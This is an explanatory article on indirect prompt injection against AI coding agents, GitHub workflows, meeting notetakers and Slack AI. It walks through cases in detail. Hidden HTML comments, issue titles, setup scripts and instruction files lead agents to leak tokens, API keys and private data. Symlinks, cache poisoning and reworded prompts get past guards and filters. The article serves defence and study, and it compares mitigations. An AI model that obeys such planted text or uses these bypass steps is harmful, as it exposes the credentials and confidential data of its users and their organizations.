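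Since Invariant's demonstration, a major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 has built in OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access through tokens. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers. If so, Ines and her employer still have to decide how much her token should permit.

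### When opening an issue is enough

In Invariant's example, the owner had to ask the agent to read the issues. RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security published in February 2026, needed no such request. It used GitHub Codespaces, a cloud development environment with GitHub's assistant Copilot built in. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, the software immediately gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt.

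The software presented the issue as the user's own request, which removed even the weak protection that labels provide. Orca's researchers tested this by adding to a feature request a harmless line asking Copilot to change its style of speech, and Copilot complied. They noted that an attacker could hide such a line in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page but still passes to the model.

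The researchers targeted a token that every Codespace receives automatically. The token was stored outside the project folder, and a guard was supposed to confine Copilot's file tools to that folder. To get past the guard, the researchers put a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another file, in a pull request. Following the planted text, Copilot loaded the pull request into the project folder. The link was then inside the folder, and the guard did not check where it led.

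The researchers used a feature of the editor to send the token out. Some data files give a web address where a description of their format is stored, and the editor downloads this description automatically. Copilot created a file with an address on the researchers' server that included the token, so the editor sent them the token when it requested the description. SecurityWeek notes that the sequence required no approval.

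The stolen token usually worked on only one repository, so a rule of one repository per session would have allowed every step of the attack. The token still made a takeover possible because it gave write access as well as read access.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the flaw, according to The Hacker News. Orca advised makers of such tools to stop prompting agents automatically with repository text, restrict automatic downloads, block links that lead out of the workspace, and issue tokens with narrower scope and shorter lifetimes. The maker of the code editor Cursor had already turned off the same automatic download after an earlier report by an Orca researcher and Ari Marzouk. Most of these measures interrupt the attack only after the injection has succeeded. Only ending automatic prompting affects how the stranger's text reaches the agent, and its protection is limited because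 a developer who then asks Copilot to fix the issue gives it the same text.

### Borrowing a reviewer's access

Even in private projects, which keep strangers out, people rarely all have the same access. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) details an attack that the security firm Manifold Security described in July 2026. It works through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for code, automated jobs and project documentation. The attacker, who might be a contractor or a junior employee, can already contribute to one project and opens a pull request there, with instructions in an HTML comment in the description. The reviewer doesn't see the comment on the screen, but Microsoft's MCP server passes the full text to the reviewer's agent.

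In Manifold's test, the agent started an automated job in another project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker could not open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where he could read it. The researchers got the same result with Copilot's command-line version and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Manifold considers this difference in access normal because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check. The attack also required an agent with permission to run tools without asking.

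Microsoft had already built a defence called *spotlighting* into the server. It wraps untrusted content in markers so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The functions that return wiki pages and build logs used it, but the function that returns a pull request did not, and The Hacker News found that the code still lacked it there on 21 July. Adding it looks easy and, like Supabase's warnings, would probably make the attack less reliable but not impossible. Programmers also have to remember the wrapper for every function that returns other people's text, and an omission is hard to notice from outside.

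Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not commit to changing the code. It pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project, which makes this a narrower threat than an issue on a public tracker. It also advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, but the page they would review hides the comment.

On 5 August Microsoft (2026) recommended its hosted version of the server over the local one that Manifold had tested. Manifold traced the fault to the server's code rather than to how clients connect to it. It did not test the hosted version, so it is unclear whether switching helps. No public report describes anyone using the technique outside Manifold's testing.

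Companies can block this attack without waiting for Microsoft. A code review rarely needs tools that start jobs, read wikis or post comments, and The Hacker News advises leaving all three out. The local server lets users load only the groups of tools they need. Without the commenting tool, the reviewer would have to copy the agent's remarks into the pull request, which takes a minute and gives him a chance to notice a confidential wiki page among them. A token restricted to the project under review would also have stopped the agent from starting a job in another project.

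### Setup notes that the agent follows

An attacker can also publish a repository and wait for developers to try it, rather than adding text to a project where the victim already works. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which runs a reward programme for flaws in AI systems, demonstrated this with Claude Code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer copies the link to an unfamiliar repository and asks the agent to get the project running.

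The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to start the program. The program stops with an error message that gives a command the user must run first to initialise it. The agent runs the command, as it would for any routine error. This starts a script that fetches a line of text from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and executes that text. In the demonstration, the text opened a remote command line on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, while the terminal showed only that the environment was ready. An attacker could then have copied every key in the environment and installed a way to return.

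Setup instructions are like a public issue in that an outsider writes them and the agent acts on them with the developer's access. They are harder to treat with suspicion because following them is part of setting up a project. The Pacman issue led the agent away from what its user wanted, but these notes contained nothing beyond the task, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's words from the repository's would probably have run the command. A developer working by hand could have been fooled too, but might have opened the script before running it.

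The repository contained a script that downloads text from elsewhere and executes it, which a careful reviewer would have questioned. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. The final command was absent from the repository, though, and no reviewer could know which text the script would download, since the attacker can change that text at any time without touching the repository.

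For this reason, 0DIN wants agents to show what a command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats this advice. For this safeguard to be reliable, the agent would have to execute the exact text it had shown, because a second download could return something different. The developer would also have to understand the text.

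### Passwords in the context before any attack

The attackers in these demonstrations had to make the agent fetch private data, but an agent may already have fetched such data during ordinary work. TechRadar reports another case that NordLayer observed, in which a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held an access token for GitLab, another code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

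The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It then reported that it had leaked credentials and recommended replacing them.

This account comes from NordLayer, a vendor that is reporting its own observation and has a commercial interest in the problem. Nobody had planted an injection, and the data went to an AI provider rather than a thief. But the assistant was reading changes proposed by other people in the same sessions as the passwords. If one of those changes had contained an injection, the agent would already have had the passwords and needed only an outbound channel to leak them. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have kept the production passwords out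 of the ten sessions, though it would not have protected the environment variables.

An informal experiment suggests that such exposure is common. Roleke put realistic but fake secrets into six projects and logged everything that coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, sent to their providers. When he asked them to look around the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. That request makes an agent likely to open configuration files, so the result may not hold for narrower tasks.

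Standing approvals can expose secrets even more widely. When a Claude Code user answers a permission request with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder. It tries to keep the file out of version control, but that safeguard applies only on the user's computer.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public repositories. Of these, 1,994 (about 2 percent) exposed 2,539 secrets in total, including the owner's password for a medical-records database. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent this. Anyone who searches GitHub can read these secrets, so an outsider can use them without an injection.

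GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, found secrets in 3.2 percent of code submissions made with Claude Code, against a baseline of 1.5 percent, according to a report cited in Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code*. The agent may not have caused the difference, since people who use it may work on different kinds of projects or have less experience.

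## Coding agents that run automatically on new issues and pull requests

Ines had to ask her agent to look at the open issues, and the victim of RoguePilot had to open a codespace. Many projects instead start an agent automatically on every new issue or pull request, using a *workflow*, a job that GitHub runs when a certain event occurs. By the time a maintainer looks at a bug report, the agent may already have labelled it, answered it or reviewed the proposed fix. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent for such jobs, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. Some of these files let anyone start the agent, while others allow only trusted users to do so.

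### What a workflow gives the agent

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains how GitHub processes a workflow file. When the event named in the file occurs, GitHub starts a *runner*, a machine that carries out the file's steps in order. Each step is either a command written by the maintainers or an *action*, a ready-made component. Projects have long used workflows to test software and publish new versions. Some newer workflows also include an action that starts an agent.

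Suppose Ines adds a workflow to her library so that an agent sorts new issues. The workflow file contains her instructions to the agent, with placeholders that GitHub fills with the new issue's title and body. It also lists the tools the agent may use, which may include a shell. GitHub gives each run a token for the repository, and the file can limit the token's permissions. Ines can also store *secrets*, such as passwords and keys, with GitHub and have the file pass them to the steps that need them. The agent's step usually needs at least the API key for its model.

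GitHub withholds the stored secrets when the ordinary trigger starts a run for a pull request from a *fork*, an outsider's own copy of the repository. A second trigger supplies them, and Isbarov and colleagues call it the natural choice for projects that want an agent to review every outside contribution.

In the GitHub MCP demonstration, an attentive owner could have refused a tool call. Nobody watches the runner, so every tool listed in the workflow file is approved in advance. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for someone to prompt the agent, because opening an issue starts the run. If the repository is public, the attacker can read the agent's exact instructions and tools in the workflow file and test the attack on a copy. The runner is safer than Ines's laptop in that it holds none of her other projects or passwords, and its token can have far fewer permissions than hers. That only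 helps if an attacker who takes over the runner can't use it to reach something more valuable.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent with five million installations, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude on every new issue to analyse and respond to it. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes a flaw he discovered in the workflow within days. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, which could run shell commands and write files. The workflow also inserted the issue's title into the agent's instructions, so the model received a stranger's text as part of the maintainers' message.

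Khan, a security researcher, wrote a title that looked like a tool's error message and told the agent to install a certain package. Installing a package can run its author's script, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository with his own key for the model. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

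The maintainers had limited the run's access to GitHub. Its token could read the code and edit issues but could not push changes, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the case (Rizwan, 2026). The only secret the agent could reach directly was the key for Claude. Anyone who reviewed this workflow alone might have concluded that an attacker could do little more than run up Cline's bill and vandalise its issue list.

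The workflow shared a *cache* with the project's other workflows. GitHub keeps a cache for each repository so that workflows can reuse packages they downloaded earlier. Any workflow on the main branch can write to it, even if the workflow's file never mentions a cache. Cline had a second workflow that published a preview version of the software at about 2 a.m. UTC each night. It loaded packages from the same cache and held tokens for publishing to npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, and to two stores for code-editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

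GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, which should have protected the nightly release. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its size limit, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker who controlled the triage run could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would then load the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

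Those tokens were for preview versions, but they could also publish regular releases, because the two extension stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product, and Cline published both versions as the same npm package. An attacker could therefore use the title of an issue to tamper with an update for all Cline users, many of whom had the extension set to update automatically.

### The unauthorized release

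Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, to its chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in response. He published his findings on 9 February, and Rizwan writes that Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. The security company Aikido had already described the same misconfiguration on 4 December 2025, more than two weeks before Cline added its workflow.

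Cline then replaced its publishing tokens successfully for the two extension stores, but on npm the staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed token. On 10 February someone anonymously told Khan that they held valid credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

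At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads during those eight hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes another security company, Socket, which put the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week. That is about 4,300 in eight hours, so the unauthorized version seems to have spread about as fast as an ordinary one. The editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected, and Cline found no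 sign that anyone had accessed users' data. The harm was small mainly because whoever held the token added something harmless, though they could have used it to publish malware.

This person probably got the token through the triage workflow, but that is unproven. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. They matched traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache poisoning, which suggests that someone had tampered with the cache. He considered the triage workflow the most obvious entry point but could not confirm it, and he writes that the release "presumably" came from someone who exploited the same flaw. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the token this way but does not identify an issue that carried the injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Willison's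 *Clinejection* (2026) both treat the link as established, although Khan's evidence does not prove it.

Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm with credentials that GitHub creates for each run, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal. Rizwan promises that any future triage agent will be read-only and have no shell. He writes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

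### When the agent posts what it has read

An attacker may not need a chain like this to read private data, because many agents post comments as part of their job. Noma Security, which had found ForcedLeak, showed this in July 2026 with GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that lets teams write workflows in plain language. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agent that read an issue's title and body when someone assigned the issue, then replied in a comment. The agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

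Noma opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi found that a small change in wording got past them. Noma describes the attacker as unauthenticated, although posting an issue requires a GitHub account, which anyone can create. The demonstration apparently used Noma's own test repositories, and Levi doesn't report a theft from a real organization.

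Data leaks here the same way as in the GitHub MCP case, except that the owner doesn't have to make a request. The leak requires an agent that can both read repositories across the organization and post public comments, and a team can have good reasons to allow each. For example, if a bug in a public product comes from a private component, an agent that can read both repositories is more likely to find the cause.

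Even an agent that can read only one repository may have valuable keys on its runner. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published an attack called Comment and Control, which he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. According to Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), all three are vulnerable because the agent reads text from an issue or pull request, treats it as part of its task and uses its tools accordingly. The attacker collects the stolen keys from GitHub and needs no server of their own.

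Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Guan put instructions for Anthropic's agent in the title of a pull request. The agent posted its Claude API key and the repository token in a comment, presented as findings of its security review. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Google's agent posted its Gemini API key in a comment on an issue, and Google paid a bounty of $1,337.

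GitHub protected Copilot Agent in three further ways. It removed sensitive variables from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned for secrets and put a firewall on the network. Guan bypassed all three. The variables were still available elsewhere on the runner, the scanner missed secrets in an altered form, and the firewall allowed the agent to push code to GitHub, which was enough to get four credentials out. The attack required a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but the instructions were in a hidden HTML comment. GitHub first called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and later paid $500. A firewall cannot block this route while the agent needs to push code, so keeping valuable keys off the runner is more useful.

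### Approvals that are safe only separately

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged of Novee Security argues that defences like these fail because the agent's *harness* makes each decision separately. The harness is the software that checks and runs the model's tool calls. It may approve a command because the command only reads a file, and later post the agent's output on the pull request because that is the default. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they publish any key the file contains.

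Meged tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories in their default configurations. He extracted secrets from Anthropic's pipeline in several rounds. Anthropic patched each flaw and paid him, but he says he learned from each patch where to look next. His final method used no connection to an outside server and left no logs. In Google's Gemini CLI, a restriction set by the operator did not apply when the command ran. In OpenAI's Codex, text written by one stage of a job could reach a later stage as trusted context.

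After Meged presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported that all three vendors had released mitigations. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* noted that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings became public.

Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" in every case. This fits the Google flaw, since a restriction that the software fails to enforce is an ordinary bug, and the fix works whatever the model does. The Anthropic findings are harder to treat that way, because a reviewer has to both read files and post comments. Meged wants the harness to check a result again when a later step uses it. Before posting a comment, for instance, the harness could check whether the text came from a file that the public cannot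 read. Novee builds AI agents for security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the vendors' patches and bounties support its account of the individual flaws.

### How many workflows have such a path

Wang and colleagues looked for similar flaws across GitHub. They collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, all using AI actions, and wrote TaintAWI, a program that analyses workflow files without running them. It marks the fields that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and traces where their contents go. It reports a flaw if this text can influence a step that has the power to act, and if no effective rule stops outsiders from starting the run. An instruction to ignore prompt injection doesn't count as such a rule, because it goes to the same model as the attack.

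The study distinguishes two patterns. In *Prompt-to-Agent*, the outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, as in Cline's workflow. In *Prompt-to-Script*, the text influences a model's output, which a later script uses. This model may have no tools.

A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository pasted each new issue's title and body into a prompt that asked an agent for suitable labels, and a script then applied the labels the agent returned. An outsider could use an issue to try to make the agent misuse its tools, or just to influence the answer that the script received.

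TaintAWI reported 519 potential flaws. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and confirmed that 496, or 3.7 percent of the workflows, were exploitable under their threat model. Of the confirmed flaws, 419 followed the script pattern and 103 the agent pattern, with 26 in both groups. The outsider's text came from an issue's title or body in 429 cases. Other people had already reported 153 of the flaws, but the maintainers had not fixed them.

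The share of flawed workflows varies greatly with the action they use:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The last two are the only actions in the table with a built-in setting for who may start them. This suggests that such settings help, though people may also use the actions for different jobs. Cline also used claude-code-action, but set it to let anyone start it. GitHub's ai-inference, which accounts for most of the flaws, only returns text, so its flaws all come from what a later script does with that text. Seven of the 26 cases in which maintainers responded to the researchers involved a file named `summary.yml`,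 so many of the projects may have copied the same template.

"Exploitable" here means that the researchers found an open path from an outsider to a consequential step. They did not attack the 496 projects, and the count doesn't show how often a model would obey or whether anyone has exploited the flaws. The flaws also vary in severity. In 391 cases, the outsider could influence a write operation on GitHub, which might be adding a wrong label to an issue or something more damaging. In 307 cases, some of which are also among the 391, the outsider could influence a shell command or another tool. The researchers also checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed.

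The study recommends checking the model's answer against a fixed list before a script uses it. If the script accepts only the project's existing labels, an outsider can at most make it apply a wrong label. The study also recommends a weaker defense, giving the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's words out of the maintainers' own message, but the agent still reads them, and Ye and colleagues found that marking text as a tool result is weak protection.

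### Stored credentials, tool grants and instruction files

Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks with their framework, GitInject, which creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attacker's issue or pull request and inspects the result. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

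Some of the attacks relied on a stored credential that is not specific to AI workflows. Most workflows begin with a standard *checkout* step, which copies the repository's files onto the runner. By default, it also saves the run's GitHub token in a settings file inside the copy so that later steps can use it. An agent with a shell can read the token there and post it in a comment, even if the workflow file never passes the token to the agent.

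Tests that only simulate an agent's tools can miss this, because a simulated repository contains no such token. The researchers ran 69 attack variants live on GitHub and in three established simulators. Of the 14 that worked on GitHub, the best simulator predicted four and the other two none. The best simulator also predicted success for eight variants that GitHub's restrictions blocked. The simulators were not designed for workflows, so these results are weak evidence of their accuracy elsewhere.

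A one-line setting stops the checkout step from saving the token. Isbarov and colleagues compared this setting with other defences on nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and also checked how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still complete:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not save the checkout token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
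| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove instruction and other Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, and accept only listed authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Not saving the token blocked three attacks without affecting the ordinary tasks. It didn't protect the key for Google's model, because the agent could recover that key from elsewhere on the runner. Removing the shell protected the key as well, but it also stopped the agent from doing one task that needed a shell. The attack on the key also required the trigger that supplies secrets to pull requests from forks. The researchers had switched Google's workflow to this trigger for their tests, so the result doesn't apply to projects that keep the ordinary trigger.

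Neither measure helped against attacks on the reviewing agent's judgement. Projects often keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The checkout copies the version in the pull request, so an outsider can add or change this file. The agent's software loads it as the project's guidance before the review begins. In one test, the researchers submitted a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file stating that another team reviewed code of that kind. Claude did not report the flaw, though it had done so without the instruction file.

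Models that ignored instructions in the text of an issue or pull request often followed them in an instruction file. None of the three Claude models obeyed any of the four attacks in ordinary text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed both attacks in instruction files. Seven of the nine models tested obeyed both file attacks. The exceptions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, show that a model can resist them, but the researchers point out that the software gives it no way to tell an attacker's file from the owner's.

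The good results on ordinary text also need some caution. Khan's issue title, worded differently from the team's, worked on Claude Opus 4.5 every time. With five runs per attack, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 percent.

Accepting pull requests only from listed authors blocked all nine attacks because every one came from an outsider, but it also denied honest outsiders automated review. Removing the agent's permission to merge code prevented it from acting on a corrupted review, but the review was still wrong, and a maintainer who relied on it could merge the flawed module. A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run before it starts. The researchers left this out of their comparison because it ends full automation, and they note that after approval the agent is as exposed as before.

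## Meeting summarizers and other assistants that post to team chat

A coding agent usually posts its results where it found the request, in a comment on the issue or pull request. A meeting summarizer summarizes what people say on a call, often including people from other companies, and sends the summary elsewhere, to inboxes, a shared document, or a channel in a team-chat program such as Slack. The people who read it may not have been on the call.

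### From an invitation to a posted summary

A notetaker commonly reads the title, description and guest list of an event on a user's calendar, then joins the call or starts recording. It may do this without being asked. *An Uninvited Guest* (Vosburg, 2026) describes how Otter.ai, a commercial notetaker, joined a Carleton College teacher's Google Meet call without an invitation.

During the call, the software turns speech into a transcript. Products differ in what else they collect. Zoom's AI Companion uses what people share over video and the names of invitees but does not read the meeting chat, according to UNC Charlotte's *What information does the Zoom AI Companion have access to?* Other software does read the chat. Snyk's *video-sdk/windows* (2026), an audit of a component for building on Zoom's video software, warns that other participants' chat messages and transcribed speech enter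 the model's context. Some notetakers also accept files that guests share.

The model then writes the summary. Google's assistant Gemini, for example, transcribes a call, lists the main points and action items, saves them as a document and emails a recap (Google, 2026). According to Google's help page, the document is also attached to the calendar event, where internal invitees can open it.

Transcripts often leave out things that everyone on the call already knew, so some designs look up background. *Tell me what I need to know* (2024) describes a method in which one prompt has the model play a participant and list up to five questions that the transcript leaves open. A later prompt has it answer them using the transcript and a supplementary file. What people say on the call therefore influences which internal facts the software looks for.

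An assistant can also carry words from one meeting into the next. *Speak for Me* (2026) describes a research system in which an agent attends a meeting on somebody's behalf. A model reads earlier transcripts and rewrites that person's proposals, questions and commitments as talking points. If a transcript attributes a guest's sentence to the absent employee, the agent may present the guest's wish as the employee's own position.

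Outsiders can contribute to almost all of this material. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send a calendar invitation with a title and description they wrote. Any meeting participant can speak, and can usually type in the chat or share a file.

### Speaking to the notetaker

People already adjust what they say in meetings to influence AI summarizers. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) describes participants who label their points "key takeaway" or "action item", repeat them, and speak early or when the subject changes, because a summarizer is more likely to keep such remarks. This is closer to lobbying than to prompt injection, since the speaker gives the model no instructions. But like prompt injection, it works because the speaker's words become part of the model's input.

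An instruction planted in a transcript can also hijack an assistant. In May 2023, Willison reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* that a ChatGPT plugin that summarized videos was vulnerable to an instruction planted at the end of a video's transcript. He called it the first injection against a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a more covert method on models that take in sound directly. The attacker searches for an altered version of a recording that makes the model behave in a chosen way, whatever the user types or says. The alteration must stay within a set similarity threshold so that listeners notice little. CyberInsider reports that the researchers tried this on 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour, including unauthorized tool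 use, with average success rates between 79 and 96 percent. In several cases, recordings prepared on open models also made commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral run web searches, download files or email user data.

Zoom meetings appear in that research only as a scenario. Many notetakers first convert speech to text with a separate program, and a disturbance that people cannot hear may not carry over into the text. A spoken instruction would be transcribed, but everyone on the call would hear it. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would probably do better to put the instruction in an event description or a file.

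The model may also refuse. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) gives an example in which meeting notes are followed by a blunt demand that the model drop its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The model declined and offered to summarize the meeting. One refusal is little evidence of how often such attacks fail, and this attack was easy to recognize. A guest telling the notetaker what to put under "next steps" is harder to recognize as an attack because other people on a call say similar things.

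### One bot, many readers

A company typically installs a chat bot once for its whole *workspace*, the collection of channels and members that make up its team chat. The bot gets one token, so every employee who uses it has the same access through it, an arrangement called *shared scope*. Suppose the token can read 40 channels, and an employee who may read only ten of them asks the bot a question. The chat server checks the bot's token, not the employee's rights, and returns messages from all 40. Unless the bot's software filters the results by her permissions, she gets an answer that draws on channels she isn't allowed to read.

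A token tied to the person who asks, like the customer-bound token in the shop example, would solve this for private answers. It isn't enough for an assistant that posts to a channel, because other people read the answer too. To be safe, the assistant may post content only where every reader is already entitled to read every source. In the title of its article on shared workspaces, the Cloud Security Alliance says that authorization must follow the audience.

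If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, a summary drawn from sources s₁ to sₙ may go to a destination d only when

R(d) ⊆ R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ).

Each added source can only shrink the set of people allowed to see the summary. Everything in the model's context counts as a source, even passages the summary doesn't quote, because the software cannot determine which passages influenced the wording.

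In an invented example, Hanne, who sells refrigeration units, and her colleague Luis are on a sales call with Felix, a buyer for a supermarket chain. All 40 people in their company's sales department may read call transcripts, and Felix heard the call himself, so 41 people are entitled to this transcript. Felix asks twice how flexible the price is. The summarizer searches for background on his company and finds a message in a private pricing channel that allows Hanne to go down from £50,000 to £41,000. The channel has six members, all in sales, including Hanne and Luis. The summary includes both Felix's question and the £41,000 limit.

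| Where the bot could post the summary | Readers | Not entitled to the pricing message | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recap email to everyone on the call | 3 | Felix | No |
| Sales department's channel | 40 | 34 colleagues | No |
| Pricing channel | 6 | Nobody | Yes |
| Private message to Hanne | 1 | Nobody | Yes |

If the bot emails everyone on the call, Felix learns how far Hanne can go on price, and the company may lose £9,000 on the sale without an attack. Similar mistakes happen in practice. Angelo (2026) quotes Arielle Patrick, a partner at an advisory firm, who says she has repeatedly seen clients lose legal privilege (the protection for confidential communication with lawyers) after a notetaker sent notes of a confidential meeting to a group that included no lawyer. In the published remark, she doesn't give the number of cases.

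Felix could also cause the leak on purpose. He might type a request in the meeting chat, worded as a note-taking preference, for the recap to include any internal remarks about his account. If the model complies, the bot reads the pricing channel with its own token and emails him the recap. Software that applies the audience rule would still block the email, because it only compares lists of readers.

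Following the rule takes extra work. Felix's recap has to come from the transcript alone, so the software must write it in a separate session from Hanne's fuller version. The company also has to keep track of who may read each source, which changes over time. For example, a colleague who joins the sales channel next month may be able to scroll back to today's summary.

The audience can change even during a call. In *security issue with transcript*, Zoom user maxmag (2025) reported that people who joined late could get a summary of the previous ten minutes, including what colleagues had said privately before the others arrived. Colleagues might use that time to agree on a price, for example.

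The audience rule does not stop tampering either. Felix might get the bot to record in the notes that Hanne had agreed to a 20 percent discount. If the summary uses only the transcript, which everyone in the sales channel is allowed to read, the rule lets the bot post the false entry there. A colleague who missed the call could then write the discount into the contract.

### Slack AI and the public channel

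An assistant can avoid much of the risk of showing private information to the wrong people by answering only the person who asked. Google's *Ask Gemini in Meet* (2025) describes a meeting assistant whose replies are private to each user. Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's Slack messages, drew on public channels and the private channels that the person asking could read. An August 2024 attack on Slack AI showed that someone outside a private channel could still obtain its contents.

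The security company PromptArmor demonstrated the attack in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. The victim kept an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel. He created a public channel, again with no other members, and posted an instruction there for Slack AI about what to answer when someone asked for the key.

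When the victim asked Slack AI for his key, its search brought both messages into the model's context. The victim was entitled to read both, so no permission check failed. The model followed the instructions in the attacker's message and displayed what looked like an error with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so if the victim clicked it, his browser sent the key to the attacker's server.

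He would have had difficulty finding out why, because Slack AI cited only his private channel as the source of the answer and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In a second test, PromptArmor used the same method to show a phishing link to a user who asked for a summary of a colleague's messages. This time, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel.

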